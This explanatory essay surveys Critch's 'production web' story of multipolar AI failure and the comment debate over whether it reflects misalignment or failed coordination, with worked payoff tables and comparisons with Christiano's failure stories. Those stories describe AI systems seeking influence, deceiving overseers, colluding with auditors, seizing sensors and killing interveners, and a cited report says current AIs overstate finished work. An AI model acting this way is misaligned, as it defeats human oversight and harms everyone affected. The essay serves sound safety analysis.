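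Putting people in the loop may matter more than the two stories suggest. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The team in Critch's version 1b follows orders, but a real team might not. Both versions provide the same deterrence, but they may differ in how likely a false alarm is to lead to war.

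Critch thought a slow war might be less likely to end in extinction, because it leaves time for someone to propose peace. Even so, two sides might reluctantly build more and more robots to hunt each other's citizens and leaders until nobody was left.

### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch argues that any robust process probably has a *control loop* keeping it going. A control loop responds to a departure from some state by pushing back towards it, as a thermostat does by switching the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. He argues that in the production web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce.

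Suppose a construction company keeps its human managers after its rivals have replaced theirs. Its quotes arrive later and its prices are higher, so customers leave. The company then either automates or shrinks, and either way human managers run a smaller part of the industry. The same pressure applies whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether banks automate or companies stop using them. Someone who knew about the loop could therefore predict that machines would replace people without knowing in what order, and could also intervene in the loop itself. Critch connects this to *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce a desired result.

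A loop of this kind can also protect people. Critch endorses a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for competition among providers of regulation, which might let oversight keep pace with technology made in many places at once. Critch also cites policy research which found that industries have sometimes raced to the top or the middle on safety rather than to the bottom, and that the direction is likely to vary by industry. To judge how competition among AI companies will affect safety, one therefore has to know what the companies are rewarded for.

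Critch and Russell cite the 2010 flash crash as a real event with no single culprit. Competing trading programs wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. The crash is good evidence that harm can arise without anyone being mainly responsible, but weaker evidence that a harmful process can resist correction, because people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. Their better example of resistance is the oil industry, which humans built but governments find very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation.

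### Two explanations of the same event

If the production web destroyed humanity, one could explain the disaster in two ways. An *agent-focused* explanation would be that many agents together caused it, each playing a significant part and none primarily responsible. An *agent-agnostic* explanation would be that competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded humans, first from control and then from existence. Critch compares the two to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradicting each other.

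The two explanations lead people to different interventions. People who focus on the agents would try to ensure that each one strongly prefers not to marginalise or kill humans, while people who focus on the process would try to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of doing business. Critch considers both kinds of intervention valuable and arguably necessary. But Critch does not say in the post how much competition is tolerable in any industry or how to measure it, and lists this as work still to do.

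Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the RAAP concept, commented on the post as tkgilbert that the idea applies where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. An analyst would then ask whether the market has monopolies or unions, what role regulation plays, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. One firm's possible actions would not be a sufficient explanation. Gilbert thought multipolar failure was most likely to come from some form of market failure, which might call for new grounds for enforcing competition law against AI companies.

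This gives the concept more practical content, because lawyers and economists already study such questions, but it also makes the concept look less new. If a RAAP is a market failure in which the participants are replaceable, then economists have long known about RAAPs, and Alexander's Moloch covers many of them. Critch did not claim otherwise, and listed earlier work on races and on Moloch among the successes of this way of thinking. Critch complained in the post that few extinction-risk researchers were giving such processes technical attention.

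### Ten firms and their boards

A small example, with invented numbers and not from Critch's post, shows how a bad outcome can depend little on who acts. Ten rival firms each have an AI system that runs the company and checks in regularly with the board. (Critch used boards that give up such check-ins when defending the production web in the comments.) Dropping the check-ins lets a firm move faster, which raises its payoff by 2. It also makes the whole market harder to understand and control, which lowers the payoff of every firm, including that one, by 0.5.

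A firm that drops its check-ins therefore gains 2 and loses 0.5, for a net gain of 1.5. The table shows a firm's result, depending on what the other nine have done.

| Other firms that have dropped check-ins | This firm keeps them | This firm drops them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −4.5 | −3 |

In every row, the firm does better by 1.5 if it drops the check-ins. If all ten firms reason this way, each gains 2 but loses 0.5 for every firm that drops them, and ends at −3. All ten would have preferred that everyone keep the check-ins and stay at 0.

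The order in which the firms move doesn't affect the final result, so an observer could predict it without knowing which firm would go first. Each firm gains 1.5 by dropping its check-ins, whether it moves first or tenth. The first firm's gain has shrunk to 0 by the time the fourth firm moves, and the fifth firm's move puts it at a loss. It still has no reason to bring the check-ins back, because it would lose another 1.5.

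One firm's restraint does not change much either. If a single board insists on its check-ins, that firm ends at −4.5 and the other nine at −2.5. Each rival is 0.5 better off than if all ten had dropped their check-ins, but that gives it no reason to keep its own. Five firms could do better with a binding pact to keep their check-ins. If the other five dropped theirs, the members would end at −2.5 instead of −3. But the outsiders would end at −0.5, so every member would rather be an outsider.

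Now suppose a regulator charges a levy of 1.6 to any firm that drops its check-ins. Dropping them now leaves a firm 0.1 worse off than keeping them, whatever the others do, so all ten firms keep them and stay at 0. Any levy above 1.5 has this effect, provided the regulator can see whether the check-ins take place and has authority over all ten firms. A firm in a country without the levy would drop its check-ins, much like the companies that move to lax countries in version 1c, and each of the other firms would lose 0.5.

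*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a more general economic model with the same structure, in which firms can replace workers with AI. A firm that does this keeps all the savings on wages, but its former workers spend less, and the lost sales are spread evenly across all the firms in the market. If *s* is the saving per job, *ℓ* the spending that disappears with the job and *N* the number of firms, a firm that automates a job gains *s* − *ℓ*/*N*. When all the firms automate, each gains only *s* − *ℓ* per job, which may be negative. The ten-firm example is the case where *s* is 2, *ℓ* is 5 and *N* is 10.

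The model also lets firms choose how much to automate, with each further job harder to hand over than the last. They then automate too much even for their own profits, although they can all foresee the result. Suppose AI costs 30% of a wage, laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income in the industry. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. Agreements among only some of the firms narrow this gap but do not close it. A tax on each automated job closes it if the tax equals the loss that the firm imposes on the others, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). In the ten-firm example that would be 4.5, but a smaller tax is enough there because the firms face an all-or-nothing choice.

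The result supports Critch's claim that foresight alone may not stop a harmful process. It also complicates Gilbert's suggestion about competition law. In the model, a monopolist does not automate too much because it bears the whole loss of sales, and excessive automation gets worse as the number of firms rises. Breaking up large AI companies could therefore worsen this failure, even if it helped with others.

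Neither the ten-firm example nor the model ends in human extinction. In the model, firms suffer because their human customers have less to spend, whereas companies in the production web eventually stop needing human customers. Those companies would then lose even the limited reason for restraint that firms have in the model. Both the example and the model also depend on the payoffs they assume. If dropping the check-ins cost the firm itself more than 2, perhaps because its unsupervised AI soon made expensive mistakes, every board would keep the check-ins without a levy.

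### Do markets always adopt the most efficient option?

Adam Shimi had every newcomer he mentored in alignment study Critch's post, and his review in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023) ranks it among the most important ever written on AI catastrophe. But he found some of its assumptions unconvincing. Almost all its stories, he said, assume that a significant part of the economy can and does always make the most efficient change. In them, companies replace a job as soon as software can do it, and automated banks take over when human ones are too slow. In reality, large companies can survive for a long time without being efficient, and customers may turn against those that automate. Shimi expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors.

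AI adoption figures give the objection some support. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), the US Census Bureau found in late April 2026 that 19.8% of American businesses had used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Large technology companies were adopting it aggressively, while adoption elsewhere was slow but accelerating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors. Coding assistants, by contrast, became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release.

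These figures show that competition does not force every firm to automate at once, but a delay is a problem for Critch's argument only if it lasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption mixed. Electricity took decades to raise measured productivity and still transformed the economy, and AI is spreading faster than electricity did. More capable systems might also remove the obstacles to their own use. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the costs of integrating AI reduce the excess automation without eliminating it. When firms automate some jobs but not all, doubling those costs halves the excess. But the model assumes that firms maximise profit, so it does not address Shimi's point about companies that can afford not to.

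The production web also needs only enough automated companies in a handful of industries to supply one another, even if the rest of the economy is inefficient. But one of those industries is utilities, where many firms are regulated local monopolies without close rivals. Such an electricity company could keep human managers for years without losing customers. A fuller version of the story would have to explain what pushes these companies to automate, or how the rest of the web could function without them.

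Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of Shimi's point about angry customers in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticising recent accounts of gradual human disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it, and Jedlička expects this to slow, divert or reverse the trend, perhaps through serious conflict. Those accounts include *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which quotes Critch and Russell's analysis of the production web as expressing the same concern.

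Critch's stories include some opposition. People in version 1c demand a shutdown, and some companies in the 2023 retelling refuse to replace their staff. This opposition always arrives too late or costs too much, but the stories contain no argument that it would. Jedlička relies on historical analogies that he describes as mainly heuristic, and does not estimate how strong resistance would be. A protest movement would have a much easier task at step 2 of the production web, when managers were losing their jobs but people still ran the banks, courts and power stations, than at step 7.

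## The alignment-first view: the stories describe misaligned AI

In the comments under Critch's 2021 post, several alignment researchers objected that the production web illustrates a problem their field already works on. They thought its companies destroy humanity because the companies' AI systems do not do what their owners want. If so, getting each system to serve its owners well would prevent most disasters of this kind, however many systems there were.

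One of them, Vanessa Kosoy, wrote that neither the management assistants nor the DAOs in the stories are aligned with the goals of their individual users and owners. She acknowledged three problems that a world of many AI systems could have, but said the stories did not seem to be about any of them. First, systems that are each aligned with a different user might still produce a result that all the users dislike. Second, aligned systems may have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so making them safe can't reduce their performance much. Kosoy suspected that it would always reduce performance somewhat, and that aligned systems would therefore need a large head start. Third, a system with several users has to balance what they want.

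Critch replied that he had in mind exactly this situation, where systems serving different users jointly produce a bad result. He also asked whether Kosoy judged the systems misaligned because of a particular decision one of them made, or was reasoning backwards from the bad ending. This was a fair challenge, because if every outcome that nobody wanted counts as proof of misalignment, the objection can never be wrong and doesn't help identify what to fix.

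Some details in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* support Kosoy even apart from the ending. Critch describes board members who cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or appeasing them, and an aligned system would presumably tell them if they asked. He also writes that the companies' "true objectives" are opaque networks that engineers tuned for productive business practices. The DAOs are harder to judge. One deceives the public by running news sites without revealing that it owns them, but it could still be doing what its developers wanted, which Critch never describes.

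### Why would the shareholders lose out?

Paul Christiano also thought the story strongly suggested misaligned systems, and he questioned it almost line by line. Suppose every machine in a company has the goal of benefiting the shareholders. The company will still automate fully, trade with the rest of the web and produce about as efficiently as any other. Christiano asked when it would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests, and how the goal of benefiting them could disappear if all the machines have it. He also asked why the company would lose control of its wealth and become unable to pay any out.

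Christiano agreed that competition pushes companies to produce a great deal, but this doesn't determine what people do with the proceeds. A mining company has to dig cheaply to keep up with its rivals, but it doesn't have to want ore for its own sake. Companies today produce because production earns money for other purposes. Christiano saw two possible explanations if a machine comes to value production in itself. Someone who valued production as a means may have handed control to a system that values it as an end, which is an ordinary alignment failure. Or the web as a whole may have started pursuing goals that none of its members has, in which case Critch had not explained how that happens.

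Christiano also questioned the story's ending, in which food and oxygen run short while the machines still get the factories and electricity they need. Aligned machines would presumably put the same effort into securing what people need, so he asked Critch to describe concretely how that effort fails.

Christiano could think of two answers. The chief executives might have handed control to unaligned successors, which would make Kosoy right. Or they might want to help people but be unable to afford it, because rivals that spend nothing on people would overtake them. In that case, he asked what the expense was, since a company can build up resources as fast as its rivals and still let its shareholders decide how to use them. He thought supporting humans would cost far too little to decide who wins.

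Another commenter disputed a premise of these questions, that companies aim to benefit their shareholders. Companies mostly try to raise the value of their shares, which can hurt those same shareholders. A company can gain value by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, by locking in and then exploiting customers who also own its stock, or by ruining a competitor in which its investors also hold shares. An AI system that perfectly served the company's existing goal could do all of this.

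That gives Critch an explanation of how loyal machines could harm their owners, which the production web lacked. It also shows that calling a system "aligned" is incomplete until we know whom or what it is aligned with. A system aligned with the shareholders as people would refuse to poison them, while one aligned with the company's share price might not. Still, courts and regulators already deal with harms like these, and much more has to go wrong before such harms kill everyone.

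Critch answered that he had meant the story as a *bargaining failure*, in which all parties would prefer some agreement but do not reach it, and regretted not using the phrase in the post. He would have called the companies, with their opaque objectives, "imperfectly aligned", but was happy to say "misaligned" if Christiano preferred. Christiano thought the companies could do better without a bargain, most obviously by each benefiting its own shareholders. He also wondered how the shareholders could fare so badly if, as Critch believed, companies have strong enough incentives to solve alignment by themselves.

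### The automated chief executive

The most detailed exchange came from Christiano's question about why an aligned chief executive wouldn't discuss the situation openly with the board. Even if all the companies were heading toward an outcome that none of them wanted, he suggested, an aligned one should be glad to explain this and get people's help in avoiding it.

Critch replied with a short history of how the conversation stops.

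1. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly. The board's comments keep its decisions closer to what the board wants. Critch calls these meetings "alignment check-ins".
2. The board finds that the meetings make the company slow and uncompetitive, so it tells the system to do more and more without them.
3. The system may warn that its decisions will now match the board's wishes less well. The board tells it to go ahead anyway.
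4. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. But neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to arrange a deal, and Critch mentions competition law as one obstacle.
5. The companies' systems do strike deals about simple aims, such as raising production. They fail to strike them about complicated aims, such as protecting human values, or about anything that would slow production, such as keeping humans alive.

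In the same reply, Critch objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to think of it as a quantity, which falls gradually in this story. Each board accepts this decline in its own company but wishes the other boards would not accept it in theirs. He called the chief executive highly, though not perfectly, aligned because it keeps the board satisfied with its decisions given the competition the company faces.

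Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment but thought this system had very little of it. He wrote that keeping someone content with each decision while drifting further from what they really want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He compared it to two assistants he considered clearly misaligned. One takes your belongings and won't return them when you ask, and you can prevent this only by checking on it every day, which stops you from acting quickly. The other behaves well only when you can check, and understands that its other actions will lead to your death. He thought companies would get the automated chief executive if researchers made no progress on alignment at all and someone gave existing systems the job.

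Recent systems make that remark look reasonable. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI systems often oversell their work, play down or omit problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. They do this mostly on large, difficult tasks whose results a program cannot easily check, and running a company is such a task. A system can behave like this without any race between companies. But companies still deploy such systems, roughly as Critch expected. He later wrote that each part of the production web is aligned well enough for the people dealing with it to let it keep running, and that the danger comes from how little they require of it.

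A commenter suggested that much of the disagreement depended on how hard the check-ins are. If one team can complete a check-in in a couple of days, the system needs only light correction, and Critch has reason to call it slightly misaligned. If a check-in takes a large share of the human effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. Neither had put a figure on the difficulty, but the commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as systems grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy and become uneconomic anyway.

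Christiano also thought the story clashed with Critch's earlier case against alignment research. In 2020 Critch had treated reliability as practically the only thing that decides when companies release a system. But in the production web, companies knowingly adopt less reliable systems because those systems are more capable. Critch replied that companies wait until a system is reliable enough to maintain or increase its owner's competitive advantage, which can be well short of the reliability a safe world economy would need.

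This makes the two positions consistent, but it somewhat weakens the case for Critch's low opinion of alignment research. If boards give up alignment because it slows them down, research that makes alignment faster and cheaper gives them less reason to give it up. Critch admitted this, but he still thought an additional researcher would do more good by working on how companies and countries could reach agreements.

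### Yes-or-no, or a matter of degree?

Critch disliked the yes-or-no use of "aligned" because tiny failure rates add up, as in his argument about a million operations. If each of a system's decisions has a 0.9999 chance of being acceptable, the system will make about a hundred bad decisions in a million, and calling it "aligned" hides this. But those bad decisions threaten humanity only if some of them do irreparable harm, and most business decisions don't.

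Critch considered one way to defend the yes-or-no usage. A system that is aligned well enough might correct its own remaining faults, and "aligned" could then describe any system that would do so. He doubted that the range of such systems was wide. He also doubted that anyone could identify the limits of that range by examining the system alone, because they might depend on other things, such as how other parties in society bargain.

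One commenter made the worry more exact with an example of two AI systems that each give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. Their designers have trained them to settle on a Nash equilibrium, where neither system can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium might be a ruthless contest for resources that leaves the Earth uninhabitable.

Here is how this could happen, using invented numbers. Each system can hold back or grab resources. Each grab does 2 units of damage to what humans value. If only one system grabs, it also takes 20 units of resources from the other, but if both grab, neither gains any. A system that grabs alone therefore scores 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 2 = +0.2. The table gives one system's score for each combination.

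| | The other holds back | The other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **This system holds back** | 0 | −3.8 |
| **This system grabs** | +0.2 | −3.6 |

Grabbing is better by 0.2 whatever the other system does, so both grab and both end at −3.6, even though each cares mostly about people. A single system would have no rival to take resources from and would leave people alone. So the number of systems matters here, as Critch maintained.

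However, a small improvement in alignment also prevents the contest. A system no longer gains by grabbing once its weight on human values exceeds 10/11 (about 0.909), so 0.91 is enough. If the prize were 40 units instead of 20, the weight would have to exceed about 0.952. How well aligned a system needs to be therefore depends on how much it can win from its rivals, and can't be determined by examining the system alone.

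The commenter who proposed the example also saw a way to avoid the contest it describes. Many alignment researchers imagine a system that plans only in ways it predicts its user would approve of and doesn't separately seek resources. Such a system would join a ruinous contest only if it predicted that people would want it to.

### Christiano's default routes

In the comments on Critch's 2020 post, Christiano had already sketched how aligned AI might fit into a world of many people. If researchers learn to align one system with one person, he saw two "default" ways to extend this to many people, neither of which needs a new kind of institution. First, the same methods can align a system with an organisation, so the firms and governments we already know how to form would use AI. Second, systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies, as their users do now. For example,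 a tenant's system could negotiate a lease with the landlord's, and a voter's system could read a long bill and tell her how it would affect her rent. Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain, and asked which of them technical research could address.

Critch replied to this proposal that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency need not make society safer. He argued that whether a system fits into society depends on how it is built as well as on what it is trying to achieve. As a rough analogy, both lawyers in a trial may serve their clients faithfully, but the trial works only if each files evidence that the other side can read.

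Critch conceded to Christiano that an extremely well-aligned system that could modify itself might make itself open and fair because that would make its users safer. He did not want to depend on this, and preferred to build systems with those features from the beginning. With good enough alignment, the two approaches could therefore lead to the same system, and Critch's argument is about the imperfect systems that come before it.

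Before she raised her objection, Kosoy had also commented on the 2020 post, and there she took the social side of the problem seriously. She distinguished *atomic* alignment, of one AI system with one user, from *social* alignment, of all AI systems together with society. In her view, if atomic alignment falls behind AI's capabilities, the future contains almost nothing that people value. If atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment does not, a small part of the population gains absolute power and abuses it, possibly after wars between factions. Everyone benefits only if both keep up. Kosoy was not convinced that social alignment should be the main focus, because it might be easy once atomic alignment was solved, or impossible to work on before then.

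Christiano asked what would stop firms and governments from using aligned AI to represent their shareholders and citizens. Kosoy answered that the outcome depends on how much AI power money can buy. If large companies and states can afford powerful systems and most people cannot, a free market would let them gain power until the rest of the population became irrelevant, even if every system were aligned with its owner. Kosoy thought the only remedy might be for the state to enforce wide access to AI, much as it now enforces a monopoly on violence.

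Giving everyone an equally good system might not be enough either. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies have more to gain from AI than people do. Companies now have to divide their thinking among many employees, which loses information and delays decisions, and AI removes that handicap. A company's systems can also share one aim and pool what they know, while individuals' systems each pursue a different aim. If so, Christiano's two routes could conflict, because the one that strengthens firms and states may outpace the one that strengthens individuals. The claim that companies will gain more is a prediction, though, with no measurements to support it. And if companies' systems are aligned with their owners, some humans still hold the power.

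Christiano's questions about shareholders are therefore hardest to answer when applied to people who own shares. They apply less well to someone who owns none, lives under a government that no longer needs her work, and has a much weaker assistant than the bank's. But she risks losing influence to other people, whereas Critch's stories end with everyone dead, including the owners.

### Ten firms: is the fault in the AI or in the instruction?

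The ten-firm example simplifies the two sides' disagreement. A firm that drops its check-ins gains 2 but lowers every firm's payoff by 0.5, including its own. Each board therefore gains a net 1.5 for its firm by dropping them, but when all ten do so, each firm ends at −3.

Suppose every firm's AI is aligned in the plainest sense, in that it tries to do what its board wants. Each AI honestly warns its board that all ten firms will end at −3 if they all drop the check-ins. The board believes the warning but drops them anyway, and the AI obeys. Any fault lies in the instruction, although no board could have done better by changing its own instruction alone. On this reading Critch is right, and making the systems more obedient or more honest won't help unless they can negotiate a pact for their boards.

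The loss of 0.5 could come partly from unsupervised AI doing things that the board would have stopped, and partly from a market that moves too fast for customers and auditors to follow, even if every system in it is aligned. Better alignment reduces only the first part. If each firm that drops its check-ins causes every firm a loss of *h*, and all ten drop them, each firm ends at 2 − 10*h*.

| Cost of one firm's move to every firm (*h*) | Each firm's result when all ten drop check-ins |
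|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 |
| 0.3 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +1 |

Boards drop the check-ins in every row because a firm always gains 2 − *h* by doing so. When *h* is below 0.2, they are right to drop them, and nobody needs a levy or a pact. So if more than 0.3 of the original 0.5 comes from AI misbehaving when nobody is watching, solving alignment means that dropping the check-ins leaves the firms better off, and Christiano is right. If most of the loss comes from speed, all ten firms end up worse off even with perfectly aligned systems. Neither Christiano nor Critch offered evidence about the proportions, which probably differ between industries.

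Extinction is harder to blame on the instruction. The board members would also die without oxygen, and a board that cancels its routine meetings has not asked its chief executive to hide a threat to everyone's lives. Critch has to concede that his ending requires AI systems that either badly fail their principals or do not foresee the disaster. He could avoid that concession by treating oxygen as a commons. Each company might use so little of it that stopping alone would save nobody, and a loyal system would truthfully tell its board so. But then the boards would know what was happening long before the end, and governments could know too. Carl Shulman, who sided with Kosoy and Christiano in the comments, expected aligned advisers to alert the great powers in time.

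Critch's account also poses a problem for Christiano's view. The boards knowingly choose the less faithful system after a warning, and a better alignment method doesn't help a company that refuses to use it. Christiano partly accepted this. He agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, and he doubted that commercial incentives would push companies to a safe level of alignment, because people would be reasonably happy with systems that only appeared to do a good job.

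Intent alignment also cannot correct a principal who wants the wrong thing, and Critch later built a version of the story on this point. Two cultures both intend to preserve human values. In one, a group emerges that cares more about efficient business than about people, and its AI systems are aligned with it. Its methods make that culture richer and stronger, so the other culture feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. The people who come to power care little about human survival, and their AI systems are aligned with them. Christiano asked why the ruthless group would outcompete people who cared about human flourishing and still invested for the future. He noted that one obvious advantage would be a willingness to deploy misaligned AI that the others refused to use. Critch had ruled that out by making the group's AI systems aligned, so he needed a different explanation for its advantage.

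## The combined view: coordination and alignment must both fail

In April 2021, within two weeks of Critch's post, Christiano published his own story of an AI disaster and remarked that it was similar to Critch's in many ways. The two disagreed about what researchers should fix, but some readers concluded that they were describing the same catastrophe. In their view, it happens only if developers fail to build AI that does what people want and competitors also fail to agree to hold back.

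### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) describes in two parts the gradual AI failure he expected. He wrote it because he doubted the usual picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise.

In the first part, AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so society gets much better at hitting targets it can measure, such as profit or reported crime. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice, for example, can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the advice was good. At first, getting better at hitting measurable targets mostly helps people. Later, companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.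 Investors own ever more valuable shares, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influence.

For a while people notice such problems and choose better targets. Eventually that work also becomes too complicated for them, and they leave it to more systems trained by trial and error. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

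In the second part, some systems seek influence for its own sake. Training favors whatever performs well, and these systems perform well because doing so earns them more responsibility. Testing for good behavior may only reward the systems that are best at appearing well behaved. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. The systems stay useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures. The failure could also be quiet, with machines ignoring an order from military leaders.

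Competition matters less in this view than in Critch's. It explains why a state can't safely stop, but Christiano thought a very fast takeoff would produce essentially the same problems inside a single laboratory.

Readers were unsure how the first part ends. Carl Shulman complained in the comments that a Vox article had taken it to mean that humans would become irrelevant, when machines would end up controlling all military force. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear. He thought systems of the first kind could avoid openly killing people for quite some time, but a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after things had gone badly wrong. Shulman doubted that the halfway stage would last. He argued that people would use fairly well-aligned AI to repair the damage if they had it, but if they had lost the power to reverse things, they would go on to lose nearly everything.

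### A competent society that still fails

Christiano's 2021 *Another (outer) alignment failure story* examines in more detail what happens when people do respond. *Outer* alignment means that developers train a system on a target that matches what they really want, and *inner* alignment means that the trained system adopts that target. In this story, the systems adopt their target, but the target is wrong.

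AI takes over factories, shipping, investment and weapons design. People can no longer judge a robot's design or a war plan, so they judge the results. Some early results are alarming. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, drones let the other side take a city as long as the reports from the city still look good.

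People respond to these failures sensibly. They penalise systems for anything that later turns out to be fraud, audit the auditors, and install so many cameras that corrupting one achieves little. When drones that nobody can trace threaten to rob and kidnap people, governments find rules that make attacks traceable, and these rules work even though no human understands how.

None of these repairs changes the machines' goal, which is to achieve an outcome that people will judge good in hindsight. As the machines grow more capable, controlling the evidence becomes easier than making the world good. In the end they seize the sensors and data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

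Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, and Christiano answered that they all were. Aligned watchdogs would have explained how the sensors might be corrupted and what policies could prevent it. No machine in the story is trying to help people and failing because of how it interacts with the others. But Christiano also listed several things that could have prevented the ending, including deals made in advance and a strong, competent world government.

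The table compares this story with Critch's production web.

| | Production web | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* |
|---|---|---|
| **Who fails** | Companies automate to keep up with rivals, boards lose track of what their companies are doing, and regulators fall behind | Developers never find a way to train AI that really helps people, although institutions respond well to each accident |
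| **When people notice** | Boards worry earlier, but certainty comes only when the factories are already well defended | Many people are frightened from early on, but the final breakdown leaves no trace in any report |
| **Why they cannot stop it** | They depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot overcome their defences | At first, a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant; later, people can check the machines only by asking other machines |

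For a long stretch of Christiano's story, people understand the new economy well enough to shut it down, but they don't because the United States would have to get China to stop too. An agreement between the two countries could have halted the process at that point. In Critch's story, the remedy could have been alignment instead of coordination, because aligned AI could have warned the boards while they still had power to act.

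Christiano set his story in a world where alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He put it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count and did not offer it as a forecast. The period of rapid change in the story lasts about three years. He guessed that the real one would last between three and 30, and thought a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He also suspected that a real society might break down earlier, with AI stealing from people everywhere while they argued about what to do.

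### Removing either failure

Rohin Shah summarised both stories in an alignment research newsletter in mid-April 2021. He found them quite similar and thought they reasonably described one plausible way to fail. Critch had framed the problem more as a failure of coordination and Christiano more as a failure of intent alignment, but Shah thought both stories depended on both failures. If people eliminated either failure, or made it much less severe, the story "would no longer seem very plausible". Critch agreed. Shah still leaned towards alignment as the better use of technical researchers' time, though he thought a person's own interests mattered more.

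A commenter on Critch's post connected this to the *alignment tax*, the extra cost or lost performance of using an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. Suppose aligned management software is 20% slower than unaligned software, and a company loses its customers if it falls more than 5% behind its rivals. Researchers could solve the problem by reducing the tax to below 5%, or governments could require every company to use the aligned software, so that they all slow down together. Partial progress on both can also be enough. If researchers cut the tax to 12% and a subsidy lets companies survive being 15% slower than their rivals, they can use the aligned software.

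But people can accept the alignment tax only if someone can offer them an aligned system. In Christiano's story, nobody knows how to build one, however much they spend. An agreement could slow or pause automation and give researchers more time, but people would still need to solve alignment before they could safely continue.

Shah was also discussing two particular stories, and other catastrophes may require only one of the two failures. If takeoff is fast enough, a single laboratory's misaligned system might take control before rivals have anything to coordinate on. In Critch's story of two cultures, the AI systems faithfully serve ruthless people, and the failure is among humans.

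Critch's wider position depends on cases of that second kind. He expected companies to solve alignment because doing so is profitable. If they do, a catastrophe that also requires alignment to fail becomes unlikely, however badly people coordinate. So the combined view fits Critch's production web better than it fits his general argument that alignment is not enough.

### Can constant oversight keep imperfect systems safe?

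Sammy Martin, another commenter on Critch's post, thought the practical disagreement was about whether people could stay safe through constant vigilance. Martin had in mind AI systems that pursue a flawed target, such as profit or approval, without hidden goals. Because such systems respond to incentives, people might keep them in check with good institutions, close monitoring and less competition, as governments try to do with banks.

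In Martin's reading, Christiano thought it was almost always easier to fix the cause of the misalignment, while Critch thought better oversight was sometimes more realistic. Christiano's 2021 story is then a counterexample to relying on vigilance, because people in the story try it and it works for a while before failing catastrophically.

A single invented story is weak evidence, but Christiano had given a more general reason in 2019. To suppress a system that seeks influence, overseers need to understand it better than it understands them. Once AI can outthink people, the overseers must be largely automated, and these automated overseers may go wrong in the same way. The auditors in the 2021 story don't help people decide what to do, because some never find a problem and others always report one but can't demonstrate it in terms a human would follow.

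Critch could answer that oversight fails here because automation moves faster than it does, and that better agreements would slow automation. This is a good answer for systems with flawed but visible aims. It is less convincing for systems that hide their aims, since they could also use the extra time to prepare.

Later in 2021 Martin, with help from Sam Clarke, used the word "hackability" for how far short-term fixes can keep AI systems behaving as intended. If it is high, vigilance works. If it is very low, AI causes obvious accidents early, and people may be frightened into stopping. The worst case may lie in between, where the fixes fail only after people have deployed AI everywhere. Martin and Clarke saw a strong case that existing methods were leading to this middle case. The best available approach to outer alignment was to train systems to produce results that looked good to people,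 much as in Christiano's story.

### Two ways of sorting the scenarios

Clarke and Martin had by then compared seven stories of AI takeover, sorting them by how fast AI progressed, whether one system or many took over, and what the systems were trying to do.

| Scenario | Progress | AI in control | What the AI pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box", the classic single superintelligence | Fast | One system | A badly chosen target, or an arbitrary goal picked up in training |
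| "Flash economy", Critch's fast story of automated organisations | Fast | Many | Production and exchange |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Slow | Many | Measurable substitutes for what people want |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Slow | Many | Results that look good to people |
| Production web | Slow | Many | Output |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Slow | Many | Arbitrary goals that lead it to seek influence |
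| One project gradually pulls ahead | Slow | One in the end | Varies |

The production web thus counts as an alignment failure in this scheme, as Kosoy and Christiano had argued. Clarke and Martin ranked its target worse than those in part 1 or in Christiano's 2021 story, because companies that maximise output aren't trying to please anyone.

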